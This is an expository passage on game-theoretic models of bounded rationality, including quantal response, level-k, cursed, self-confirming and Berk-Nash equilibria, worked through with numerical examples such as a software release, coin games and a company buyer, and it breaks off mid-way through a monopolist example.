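# Assessing agents with distorted beliefs using equilibrium models of bounded rationality

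## What does it mean to act rationally on a wrong belief?

Equilibrium models of bounded rationality are mathematical models of agents who fall short of full rationality in some specific way. An agent is anyone or anything that chooses between actions, such as a shopper, a company, a government or a computer program. Full rationality has a narrow meaning in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what several agents do. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) describes fully rational agents as forming correct beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and then choosing the best action given those beliefs. An agent can fail at one of these and succeed at the other. For example, a doctor might misread a scan and then prescribe the right drug for the illness she thinks she sees. Her only mistake is in reading the scan, so more training in pharmacology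 would not help her.

### Beliefs, payoffs and best responses

A belief is the probability an agent assigns to something being true or happening. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. This is the usual definition, and *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it with the word "utility" instead of "payoff". A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given the agent's beliefs.

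Take an agent that has written a piece of software and can either release it untested or test it first. An untested release brings 10 if the software works and costs 90 if it fails. Testing first brings 0, say because the delay uses up the gain. If p is the chance of failure, the expected payoff of releasing is

10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p,

which is above zero only when p is below 0.1. The agent believes that p is 0.05. By its own reckoning a release is worth 5, testing is worth 0, and so releasing is its best response. The true chance of failure, however, is 0.3. The objective payoff of the release, meaning the expected payoff computed with the true probabilities, is 10 − 30 = −20.

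Under the standard theory of choice, an agent who acts on a wrong belief can still be rational. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, traces that theory to Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences between uncertain options satisfy certain axioms acts as if she held a single set of probabilities and maximised expected utility. The axioms require her preferences to be consistent with one another, but do not require her probabilities to match the world. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, likewise call a player rational if he maximises his utility given his beliefs.

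The outcome of one release is also weak evidence of whether the agent chose well. Even with a failure chance of 0.3, the software works seven times in ten, and the agent then receives its 10 and appears to have judged well. This report therefore assesses agents throughout by their objective payoff, which averages over what could have happened, rather than by the result of a single release.

### Nash equilibrium makes two demands

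In the software example, the agent can be wrong only about its own product. Once other agents affect the outcome, it also needs beliefs about them. The textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) illustrates this with two hunters. If both pursue a stag, they catch it and each gets a payoff of 2. A hunter who chases a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who pursues the stag alone gets 0. Suppose one hunter thinks the other will pursue the stag with probability q. Her expected payoff is then 2q from the stag and 1 from the hare, so the stag is a best response only if q is at least one half.

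A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by switching while the others stay as they are. The hunters have two such pairs of actions: both pursue the stag, or both chase hares. Osborne divides the idea into two components: each player chooses rationally given her belief about the others, and every player's belief about the others is correct. If one hunter chases a hare because she expects her companion to do the same, but the companion pursues the stag, her choice is a best response to her belief, yet the pair of actions is not an equilibrium. Only the requirement of correct beliefs fails, and her payoff is 1 lower than if she had pursued the stag too.

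The demand for correct beliefs is the more surprising one, since nobody tells the players what the others will do. Osborne justifies it by experience. In his account, members of large populations repeatedly meet at random, so each learns how a typical opponent behaves without getting to know any particular one. Aumann and Brandenburger show that if every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can also reach equilibrium by accident. For example, if two hunters each expect the other to pursue the stag, but both carelessly chase hares, they are in a Nash equilibrium even though their beliefs are wrong and neither acted rationally on them. Equilibrium behaviour is therefore weak evidence that players had correct beliefs or chose rationally.

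Osborne points out that when players depart from Nash equilibrium, the fault may lie with their choices, their beliefs, or both. Some games narrow down the possibilities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two suspects can stay quiet or inform on the other. With Osborne's payoffs, informing brings 3 rather than 2 if the other stays quiet, and 1 rather than 0 if the other informs. Informing is better whatever a suspect believes the other will do, so a false belief cannot make staying quiet rational. In one experiment that Osborne reports, 78 per cent of subjects informed in the last ten of twenty rounds against changing opponents. He does not conclude that the rest chose badly, because some of them may have cared about the other player's money, in which case the game's payoffs did not match their preferences.

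Models of bounded rationality typically relax either best response, the requirement that players choose optimally given their beliefs, or mutual consistency, the requirement that those beliefs agree with how the others actually behave, but not both. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) sorts earlier methods this way. Quantal response equilibrium relaxes best response by letting players make mistakes in their decisions, as *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) explains. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, relax mutual consistency instead. Their players hold distorted beliefs about the opponent and choose a best response to those beliefs.

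### The subjective model

A theory of false beliefs has to limit how wrong beliefs can be, and in what way. Otherwise it could explain almost any behaviour, since one can invent a belief to justify nearly any action. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) restrict beliefs by separating the objective game, which is the true environment, from the agent's subjective model. The subjective model is the set of descriptions of the environment that the agent can entertain, each of which gives the probability of every consequence for every action the agent might take.

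A subjective model is misspecified if it does not contain the true description. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a consumer who faces a nonlinear price schedule but believes it is linear. She responds to the average price when she should respond to the price of the next unit. Revising her estimate of the slope cannot correct her model, because no slope is right. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) defines a model as correctly specified when a single description in it matches the true probabilities for every action the agent can take.

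An agent can have a wrong belief without having a misspecified model. Suppose the true failure chance is 0.3, and the software agent considers both 0.05 and 0.3 possible but strongly favours 0.05. Its belief is wrong, but its model is correctly specified, so a long enough record of releases will correct the belief. An agent that considers only 0.02 and 0.05 possible will stay wrong however long the record grows, because its model excludes the true value.

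Formenti, following Hansen and Marinacci, distinguishes misspecification from other kinds of uncertainty. An agent faces risk when it is sure the chance of failure is 0.05 but does not know whether this particular release will fail. It faces ambiguity when it is sure the chance is either 0.05 or 0.3 but does not know which. Misspecification is the possibility that neither number is right. Formenti studies players who worry about that possibility and guard against it. The players in Esponda and Pouzo's framework do not worry about it, because they assign all their probability to the descriptions in their subjective model. Only an outside observer who knows the objective game can see that the model is misspecified.

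### Measuring the fit of a wrong description

An agent with a misspecified model cannot arrive at the truth, but some of the descriptions open to it predict better than others. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a description Q predicts data that really come from a distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm is positive for an outcome to which Q gives too little probability and negative for one to which Q gives too much. The formula averages these terms according to how often each outcome really occurs. The result is zero when Q matches P exactly and positive otherwise.

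Consider a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and an agent who can imagine only two kinds of coin, one with a 0.5 chance of heads and one with 0.9. The divergences are:

- for 0.5: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082
- for 0.9: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154

Both guesses miss the true probability of heads, 0.7, by 0.2. But someone who guesses 0.9 expects tails only once in ten tosses, and it comes up three times in ten. Each of those tails surprises them more than any single toss would surprise someone who guesses 0.5.

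The agent can reach the belief the formula selects without knowing the formula or the true probability. Esponda and Pouzo show why for an agent who updates by Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. After each toss, the agent multiplies the odds between its two descriptions by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result. Over many tosses, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by the difference between the two divergences, here about 0.071 a toss. If the agent starts with even odds and sees seven heads in ten tosses, the odds in favour of 0.5 are about 2 to 1. After seventy heads in a hundred tosses, they are about 1,260 to 1. The agent becomes nearly certain of 0.5, which is false, so its confidence is not evidence that it is right.

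Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that beliefs close in on the true value when the model is correct, but when it is incorrect they end up confined to a set of values, which may contain more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much richer models and identified these values as those with the smallest divergence from the truth. Two values can tie. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is about 0.7325, then 0.5 and 0.9 fit equally well. Jin notes that Berk's theorem does not select between tied values.

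The agent's actions don't affect how the coin lands. When an agent's actions do affect the data it sees, the matching concept is Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best response to the best-fitting beliefs in its subjective model. Esponda and Pouzo observe that their definition differs from Nash equilibrium only in replacing correct beliefs with best-fitting ones.

### Three questions about one decision

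An assessor who wants to judge the software release, and not merely deplore it, can now ask:

1. Was the action optimal given the belief?
2. Was the belief the best the agent could form from its evidence and its subjective model?
3. What did the result cost in objective payoff?

The answers can come apart, as the possible combinations of belief and action show when the true chance of failure is 0.3.

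| Believed chance of failure | Action | Expected payoff by the agent's own belief | Best response? | Objective payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Release | 5 | Yes | −20 |
| 0.05 | Test | 0 | No | 0 |
| 0.3 | Release | −20 | No | −20 |
| 0.3 | Test | 0 | Yes | 0 |

An agent that believes the chance is 0.05 but tests anyway gives up what it expects to be a gain of 5, and this mistake avoids a loss of 20. An agent that knows the true chance but releases anyway does exactly as much damage as one that releases because of the false belief. Someone who sees only the release cannot tell these two agents apart because, as Formenti says of betting in general, choices reveal beliefs and preferences only jointly.

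To judge the agent's belief, we need to know what it had seen and what it could conceive, which the table doesn't show. Suppose it had seen three earlier releases, all of which worked. A true failure rate of 0.3 produces such a record about one time in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so an agent that started out optimistic could reasonably still believe the rate is 0.05 and would need more data to correct its belief. Now suppose it had records of a hundred comparable releases, thirty of them failures, and a subjective model that allowed any failure rate. The best-fitting rate is 0.3, so an agent that still believes 0.05 has handled its evidence badly. Finally, suppose it had the same records but could conceive only of failure rates up to 0.05. Within that range, 0.05 has the smallest divergence, about 0.32, so the agent has drawn the best conclusion its model allows. More releases of the same kind would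 not change its belief unless someone widened the model to include higher rates.

The objective payoff an agent loses by acting on a wrong belief is the difference between the true value of the best available action and that of the action it chose. Releasing was worth −20 and testing would have brought 0, so the agent lost 20. This loss is different from the gap of 25 between the payoff the agent expected, 5, and the −20 it faced. The distinction matters when a false belief leaves the choice unchanged. An agent that believes the chance of failure is 0.2 is also wrong, but it loses no payoff because it tests, as it would if it knew the truth.

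A better-fitting belief also doesn't always lead to a higher payoff. Suppose the agent with the coin can buy a ticket that costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the next toss is heads. The true probability of heads is 0.7, so buying the ticket has an expected objective payoff of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The agent has settled on 0.5, so it expects to lose 0.1 and turns the ticket down. If it had settled on 0.9, which predicts the coin worse, it would have bought the ticket.

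## Which part of rational play does each model of bounded rationality relax?

Economists have loosened the two demands of Nash equilibrium, best response and correct beliefs, in several different ways.

### Noisy choices

In a quantal response equilibrium, players know how often the others take each action, but they do not always pick the best action in reply. They only pick better actions more often than worse ones. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built the concept from statistical models of individual choice. Most applications use the logit formula,

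P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b)),

where P(a) is the probability of choosing action a, u(a) is its expected payoff, and the sum runs over all the actions b open to the player. The number λ is the player's precision, or sensitivity to payoffs. With a precision of 2 and two actions whose expected payoffs differ by 1, the player chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent of the time. If the gap is only 0.1, this falls to 55 per cent. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* gives the two extremes: at a precision of 0 the player chooses completely at random, and as precision grows without limit the player takes only best responses.

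In a game, each player's noise also changes what is best for the others. Suppose Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. If both show heads, Ann gets 4, and if both show tails, she gets 1. If the coins differ, Bob gets 1. All other payoffs are 0. In the Nash equilibrium, Bob shows heads one time in five, which makes heads and tails equally good for Ann (4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8). Ann shows heads half the time, which makes them equally good for Bob. The size of Ann's prize for matching on heads therefore has no effect on her own play. Real players do respond to the size of their own prizes, which Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, calls the "own payoff effect".

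Quantal response equilibrium reproduces this effect. When both players have a precision of 2, Ann shows heads 72 per cent of the time and Bob 29 per cent. Heads is worth 1.18 to Ann against Bob's 29 per cent, and tails is worth 0.71. The logit formula converts this gap of 0.47 into her 72 per cent. Bob knows that she favours heads and would do best to show tails every time. He still shows heads in 29 per cent of rounds, and each time his expected payoff is 0.44 lower than it would be from tails. Both players have correct beliefs, so the loss of about 0.13 a round that each incurs comes entirely from poor choices.

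Whether these are poor choices depends on what the noise stands for. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) discusses two interpretations. The noise may be a player's error in calculating expected payoffs, perhaps because calculating them takes effort. It may also be a part of the payoff that the researcher has left out, such as Bob's enjoyment of showing heads, in which case Bob makes no mistake.

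### Noisy beliefs

Friedman's own model, noisy belief equilibrium, moves the noise from choices to beliefs. Each player's belief about the others is a random draw, and the player chooses a best response to it. Friedman requires the draws to centre on the others' true behaviour and to shift when that behaviour shifts.

Such noise can come from a small sample. Suppose Ann and Bob each remember three random rounds of the other's play and treat the frequencies in those rounds as the true ones. Ann's best response is heads whenever she thinks Bob shows heads more than 20 per cent of the time, so she shows heads if she remembers at least one head from him. Bob shows heads if he remembers at most one head from Ann. In equilibrium, Ann shows heads 64 per cent of the time and Bob 29 per cent. Friedman notes that such sampling models, which Osborne and Rubinstein introduced, approximately satisfy his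 conditions.

Noisy beliefs have thus moved Ann and Bob in the same directions as noisy choices did. Friedman proves that within any one game of this type, the two models place the same restrictions on observable behavior. An observer who watches Ann and Bob play only this game therefore cannot tell whether they make mistakes in choosing despite correct beliefs, or choose carefully but have too little data.

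The models' predictions differ when the stakes change. If every payoff grows tenfold and precision stays at 2, a player who faced a gap of 1 now faces a gap of 10 and, by the logit formula, practically never errs. With noisy beliefs, predicted play stays the same because Ann's threshold is still 20 per cent. Friedman reports that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found no such effect of scale in asymmetric coin games like Ann and Bob's. Other researchers found effects in bargaining games and in games that require several steps of reasoning, though Friedman judges most of them small.

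Actions that are bad under every belief provide another test. In Osborne's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, informing gives a payoff 1 higher than staying quiet, whatever the other suspect does. A logit player with a precision of 2 would stay quiet 12 per cent of the time, and a precision of about 1.27 would match the experiment he reports, in which 78 per cent informed. In a noisy belief equilibrium nobody ever stays quiet, so one quiet suspect refutes the basic model. Friedman studies a version in which players occasionally slip at random, however much payoff they lose by it.

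Friedman and Ward (2020), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked subjects several times what they expected opponents to do in the same game, without telling them any results in between. Most subjects gave varying answers, and Friedman and Ward argue that neither learning nor measurement error can account for the variation. In these preliminary results, noise in choices and noise in beliefs both helped to explain behaviour, but subjects also systematically violated the assumptions of both models. *M Equilibrium* (2018) relaxes the assumptions about both choice and belief. Players need only take better actions more often, and their beliefs need only rank the actions correctly, so two players may hold different beliefs about the same opponent. These weaker requirements make the predictions less precise, and *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* notes that the sets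 of behaviour they allow can be too permissive in some applications.

### A few steps of reasoning

The errors in Friedman's model cancel out on average, whereas level-k reasoning allows beliefs to be wrong in a consistent direction. A level-k player best responds to opponents who she assumes reason one step less than she does. Friedman traces the level-k model to work by Nagel and by Stahl and Wilson in the mid-1990s.

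The standard illustration of level-k reasoning is a game in which many people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2. In general, a level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows but never reaches it. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

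The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong changes one assumption of the level-k model by having each player expect a mixture of opponents from all the lower levels. For example, a level-2 player who thinks that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1 expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and picks two-thirds of that, 26.7.

Both models still assume that players best respond to their beliefs, but even a player who reasons at a high level can have wrong beliefs. Suppose that equal numbers of people play at levels 1, 2 and 3. The average is then 23.5 and the winning target is 15.6. The level-1 players are far off because they expected an average of 50. But someone who picks the Nash equilibrium number, 0, also misses the target by 15.6 and loses to everyone at levels 2 and 3. Her reasoning would be correct if all the other players were perfect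 reasoners, but they aren't.

A player's number is therefore an unreliable measure of her ability to reason. Someone capable of ten steps will pick 22.2 if she believes that the others take one. Fong (2024), in *Essays in Behavioral Economics and Game Theory*, describes an experiment, run with Wei James Chen and Po-Hsuan Lin, that held this belief fixed. Subjects played against computers they knew to be fully rational, so a sophisticated subject had no reason to use fewer steps than she could. In a comparison treatment, they faced choices that other human subjects had made earlier. Subjects showed more steps of reasoning against the computers, and the number of steps varied less from one type of game to the other. About 38 per cent showed the same depth in both types of game.

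Level-k beliefs are not based on evidence about the opponents. A level-1 player who learns that the last average was 23.5 has good reason to stop expecting 50, but the basic model has no rule for forming a new expectation. The model is therefore more plausible for a first encounter than for a game that people have played many times.

### Coarse beliefs

Players can also correctly predict how often others take each action but misread what those actions reveal. Suppose a company is worth v to its owner, where v is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The owner knows v, but a potential buyer does not. The company would be worth 1.5v to the buyer, who could run it better. The buyer makes one bid, and the owner accepts if it is above v.

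The buyer would get more from the company than the owner does at every value of v, but the best bid is 0. An owner who accepts a bid of x has a company worth somewhere between 0 and x, on average x/2. To the buyer such a company is worth 0.75x, which is a quarter less than the price. Since owners accept with probability x/100, the expected payoff is

(x/100) × (0.75x − x) = −x²/400,

which is negative for every bid above 0. Economists call this problem adverse selection: the owners most willing to sell at a given price are those with the worst companies.

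In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) model players who correctly predict the distribution of others' actions but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others privately know. A fully cursed buyer ignores this dependence entirely. She knows that owners accept a bid of x with probability x/100 and that the average company would be worth 75 to her, but she assumes that the companies she buys are also worth 75 on average. She therefore expects a payoff of (x/100) × (75 − x), which is highest at x = 37.5, where she expects to gain 14.1. The companies she acquires at that bid are actually worth 28.1 to her on average, so she overpays by an average of 9.4 when an owner accepts and loses an average of 3.5 per bid.

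Cursedness also comes in degrees. Let χ be the weight that a buyer puts on the cursed estimate of 75, with the rest of the weight on the correct estimate, 0.75x. She then bids 150χ/(1 + 3χ). At χ = 0.5 she bids 30 and loses 2.25, so correcting half of the mistake lowers her bid by only a fifth.

Jehiel introduced a related concept, analogy-based expectation equilibrium, in 2005. A player sorts situations into classes and knows only how others behave on average in each class. Jehiel's definition in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* is that the average must be correct and the player best responds as if it applied to every situation in the class. Frequent situations weigh more heavily in the average than rare ones. Suppose an opponent gives way 10 per cent of the time in ordinary disputes and 80 per cent of the time in serious ones, and nine disputes in ten are ordinary.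 A player who puts both kinds in one class expects the opponent to give way 17 per cent of the time in either, which is 7 percentage points too high for ordinary disputes and 63 too low for serious ones.

A company buyer could likewise sort companies into those worth less than 50 to their owners and those worth more. She knows how often the owners in each class accept each price, but ignores differences within the class. Her best bid is 18.75, half that of the fully cursed buyer, and she loses only 0.9. With four equal classes she would bid 9.4, and as the classes became finer her bid would approach 0. With a single class, she is the fully cursed buyer. Esponda and Pouzo prove that fully cursed and analogy-based expectation equilibrium are both special cases of Berk-Nash equilibrium.

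As Friedman notes, these two concepts both reduce to Nash equilibrium in a game with simultaneous moves and no private information, such as Ann and Bob's.

### The evidence a buyer sees

The fully cursed buyer needs to know the average value of all the companies, including those whose owners turned her down. Real buyers often learn the value only of what they buy. Esponda (2008), in *Behavioral Equilibrium in Economies with Adverse Selection*, studied players who neglect selection in the same way but whose beliefs must also fit the evidence their own behaviour produces.

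Suppose a naive buyer has been bidding 37.5. The companies she has bought were worth 28.1 to her on average, and she assumes that companies in general are worth this much. She therefore expects a bid of x to earn her (x/100) × (28.1 − x), which is highest when she bids half the supposed value, 14.1. At this lower price she buys worse companies, worth 10.5 to her on average, so she lowers her bid to 5.3, and then to 2.0. Each bid is 0.375 times the previous one, and she would stop lowering her bid only at 0.

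She now bids correctly, but she still mistakenly thinks that price and quality are unrelated. She also believes that companies are worthless, when the average one would be worth 75 to her. A buyer with the same blind spot and the same ability to choose bids 37.5 with the full record and 0 with the partial one. To predict what an agent with a distorted belief will do, we therefore need to know what feedback it gets as well as what it overlooks.

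Partial feedback does not always lead to the right action. If a company worth v to its owner is instead worth v + 30 to the buyer, the correct bid is 30, which brings an expected gain of 4.5. The fully cursed buyer thinks the average company is worth 80 to her, so she bids 40 and expects to gain 16, but her actual expected gain is 4. The buyer who learns only from her purchases settles at 20. The companies she buys at that price are worth 40 to her on average, and the best bid given that belief is half of 40, so she stays at 20. She also gains 4, as she expects. But she misjudges bids she does not make. She thinks a bid of 30 would bring 3, when it would bring 4.5.

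In this example, a buyer with correct beliefs trades 30 per cent of the time, a fully cursed buyer trades 40 per cent of the time, and a buyer who learns from purchases trades only 20 per cent of the time. The last result agrees with Esponda's conclusion that naivety makes adverse selection worse, which contradicted the earlier literature.

### Can a freely chosen distortion explain anything?

A good fit is weak evidence for a model if the modeller can choose the distortion after seeing the behaviour. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok show this for quantal response equilibrium. They treat a player's noise as a random error, with an average of zero, added to the expected payoff of each action. They prove that in any game with finitely many players and actions, a suitable distribution of errors can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in which every action has some chance of being played.

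The construction is simple when there are two actions. Suppose that one is better by 1, but the player takes the worse one 90 per cent of the time. Let the error on the better action be −2 with probability 0.9 and +18 with probability 0.1, and let the worse action have no error. The errors average zero, since 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18. Nine times in ten the better action looks worse by 1, so the player chooses the other one. This "equilibrium" fits the player's behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it, because the errors were chosen to produce that fit.

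Haile and colleagues do not conclude that the concept is useless. Researchers usually assume that errors on all actions are independent and follow the same distribution. This rules out the trick, because a player with such errors is always more likely to take a better action than a worse one. The logit formula is stricter. For a player with three actions, it confines the probabilities to a curve, although it may exclude little in a symmetric game with two actions. Haile and colleagues also recommend testing a model across related games, with restrictions on how the errors may change from one game to the next. A precision estimated from one Prisoner's Dilemma, such as the 1.27 above, will always fit that game's one frequency, so it yields a real prediction only when the researcher applies it to a second game.

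Even without a formula for the noise, the model restricts how players can behave. The chapter *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* illustrates this with a coin game like Ann and Bob's. If we assume only that players take better actions more often than worse ones, Ann must show heads more than half the time and Bob between 20 and 50 per cent of the time. That covers 15 per cent of all possible pairs of frequencies, and the other 85 per cent would contradict the model. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* reaches a similar conclusion for its own concept, which players' behaviour can contradict only if the modeller limits the beliefs about errors that players may hold.

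Models of distorted beliefs face the same objection, since a modeller can choose how to sort situations into classes. Jehiel acknowledges that nearly all applications so far have taken the classes as given, and offers three ways to justify a choice. The classes may match the statistics that players receive, the features they notice most, or the groupings that make learning easier. The first justification seems the most secure, because a researcher can check, before observing the players' behaviour, which statistics they had.

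Cursed equilibrium leaves the analyst fewer choices. Eyster and Rabin tested a single-parameter version on a broad range of experiments and found that cursed values fit better than the value that corresponds to full understanding. The better fit is weak evidence by itself, because a model that includes the standard one as a special case can never fit worse. The result is more convincing because people err in the same direction across many different experiments.

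The table sets the models side by side, with their predictions for the examples above.

| Model | Choice | Belief | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Best response | Correct | Ann shows heads 50% of the time; everyone picks the number 0; the buyer bids 0 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Noisy, with costlier mistakes rarer | Correct | Ann shows heads 72% of the time at a precision of 2 |
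| Noisy belief equilibrium | Best response | Random, centred on the truth | Ann shows heads 64% of the time with three memories |
| M equilibrium | Better actions more often | Ranks actions correctly, may differ between players | A set of possible frequencies |
| Level-k reasoning | Best response above level 0 | Others reason one step less | Numbers 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and so on |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Best response above level 0 | Others are a mixture of lower levels | Number 26.7 at the second level, with the mixture above |
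| Fully cursed equilibrium | Best response | Correct about how often others act, blind to what their actions reveal | The buyer bids 37.5 |
| Analogy-based expectation equilibrium | Best response | Correct averages within each class | The buyer bids 18.75 with two classes |
| Esponda's behavioural equilibrium | Best response | Blind to selection, fitted to the buyer's own purchases | The buyer bids 0 |

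## How can an agent that learns from evidence stay wrong?

The buyer who learned only from her own purchases ended up with the right bid but kept her false beliefs. Experience corrects many errors, but it can fail for two reasons. The agent may never see the evidence that would correct its beliefs, or its subjective model may rule out the truth.

A commuter drives to work on a main road in 30 minutes. She believes the back road takes 40 minutes, but it takes 20. She considers any travel time possible, so a few trips on the back road would correct her belief. But she expects each of those trips to waste ten minutes, so she stays on the main road, which takes 30 minutes every morning as she expects and gives her no evidence about the back road. The software agent stayed wrong for a different reason. It could consider only failure rates up to 0.05, so it could not have learned the true rate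 from any number of further releases.

### Evidence that never arrives

The commuter is in a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define this as a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when all players follow their strategies. Her beliefs about what would happen if someone acted differently may be wrong. According to Battigalli and Bordoli (2022), in *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium*, other economists called the idea "conjectural" or "subjective" equilibrium at the same time or earlier.

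"Conjectural equilibrium" comes from Pierpaolo Battigalli's undergraduate thesis of 1987. Battigalli (2012), in *Comportamento razionale ed equilibrio nei giochi e nelle situazioni sociali*, summarises the thesis in English and traces the idea to the economist Frank Hahn. In 1973 Hahn described an economy as in equilibrium when the messages it generates give agents no reason to change their theories or policies. Battigalli added the question of where the messages come from. They can only be what each player observes as a result of everyone's actions, so the modeller must specify what each player sees at the end of a round.

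One of his examples shows how much depends on this. Carol and Dan can each play safe or take a risk. Playing safe brings Carol 2 and Dan 1, whatever the other does. Taking a risk brings Carol 3 or Dan 2 if the other plays safe, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each expects the other to take a risk and learns only his or her own payoff. Both then play safe and receive the payoffs they expected, so neither discovers that the other played safe too. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either could gain 1 by taking a risk. Their mistaken beliefs would not last if each could see what the other did.

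An agent with full information about what happened may still not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. In another of Battigalli's examples, a company can stay out of a market and receive 1, or enter. If it enters, it receives 2 if the established company accommodates it and −1 if that company fights. Staying out is its best response if it thinks the chance of a fight is above one third. The established company would never fight, because it would lose by doing so, but nobody learns this because nobody enters. An observer would also see no entry in a Nash equilibrium where the established company plans to fight, even though it would not want to carry out the plan. Battigalli thinks the potential entrant's mistaken belief is the better explanation.

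He proves that this overlap is general for two players who see everything that happens in a round, so each conjectural equilibrium produces the same observable play as some Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, or with poorer feedback, play can differ from every Nash equilibrium. The exact conditions for a Nash outcome are hard to state. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of Levine and Fudenberg's theorems giving such conditions.

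Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, because correct beliefs never conflict with the evidence. Formenti gives two conditions that together guarantee that every self-confirming equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Players must be able to work out their own payoffs from what they see, and what they learn about others must not depend on their own actions. Carol meets only the first condition. She always knows her payoff, but she can infer from it what Dan did only if she takes a risk.

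A player who looks ahead has a reason to experiment, since the commuter who discovered the faster road could use it for years. But experimenting can leave the player worse off in the short run, and Esponda and Pouzo cite earlier work on learning by trial showing that an agent can rationally stop too early and keep a false belief for good. The harm can be great when the agent is a government. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs about untried actions "superstitions". They argue that such beliefs also underlie Robert Lucas's warning to policy makers that relationships in past data may not hold after policy changes, because people will respond to the change.

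### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Carol, Dan and the commuter hold beliefs that match everything they observe, but the software agent expects five failures in a hundred releases and sees thirty. Esponda and Pouzo describe a steady state for such an agent by requiring only that its belief fit the data as well as its subjective model allows.

The objective game specifies the players, the possible states of the world and their true probabilities, each player's private signals, actions and payoffs, and the consequence each player observes after acting. In each round, chance determines the state and the signals, and then the players act simultaneously. For one player, let σ(x|s) be the probability that she takes action x after signal s. Let Q(y|s,x) be the true probability of consequence y after that signal and action, given how the others play.

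A parameter θ labels each description in her subjective model, and Q_θ(y|s,x) is the probability of consequence y under that description. The model need not specify why consequences occur. For example, it can leave out the other players.

The misfit of a description is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, averaged over the situations the player meets and the actions she takes in them:

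K(σ,θ) = Σ p(s) × σ(x|s) × D( Q(·|s,x) ‖ Q_θ(·|s,x) ),

where p(s) is the probability of signal s, D is the divergence defined earlier, and the sum runs over all signals and actions. An action that she takes in half of all rounds has a weight of one half. An action that she never takes has a weight of zero, so the description can be wildly wrong about it without any penalty.

A set of strategies is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if each player has a belief, spread over the descriptions in her subjective model, such that:

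1. her strategy is optimal given this belief, and
2. the belief gives positive probability only to descriptions with the smallest possible K, computed for the strategies that the players actually use.

Because the definition gives untried actions zero weight, it also covers cases where agents never see the evidence, so both reasons for staying wrong fit into one framework. Esponda and Pouzo justify the definition by showing that if the behaviour of players who learn by Bayes' rule settles down, it must settle on such an equilibrium.

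### Why one agent alone needs an equilibrium

For the agent who watched coin tosses, we could find the best-fitting belief first and then work out what the agent would do. When actions affect the data, we have to solve for the belief and the strategy together, even with only one agent, because the strategy depends on the belief and also affects it through the weights in K.

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a monopolist who can charge a price of 2 or 10 and has no costs. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so her true average revenue is 68 or 20. She believes average sales equal a − b × price, which is correct for a = 42 and b = 4. But she considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and b from 3 to 3.5, so her model is misspecified.

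She cannot settle on either price, because the data she gets from charging one make the other look better. If she always charges 10, the best-fitting descriptions are those that correctly predict sales of 2 at that price. All of them also predict sales of at least 26.8 at a price of 2, which would bring in at least 53.6, so she should switch. If she always charges 2, the only description that correctly predicts sales of 34 has a = 40 and b = 3. It predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, which would bring in 100, so she should switch back.

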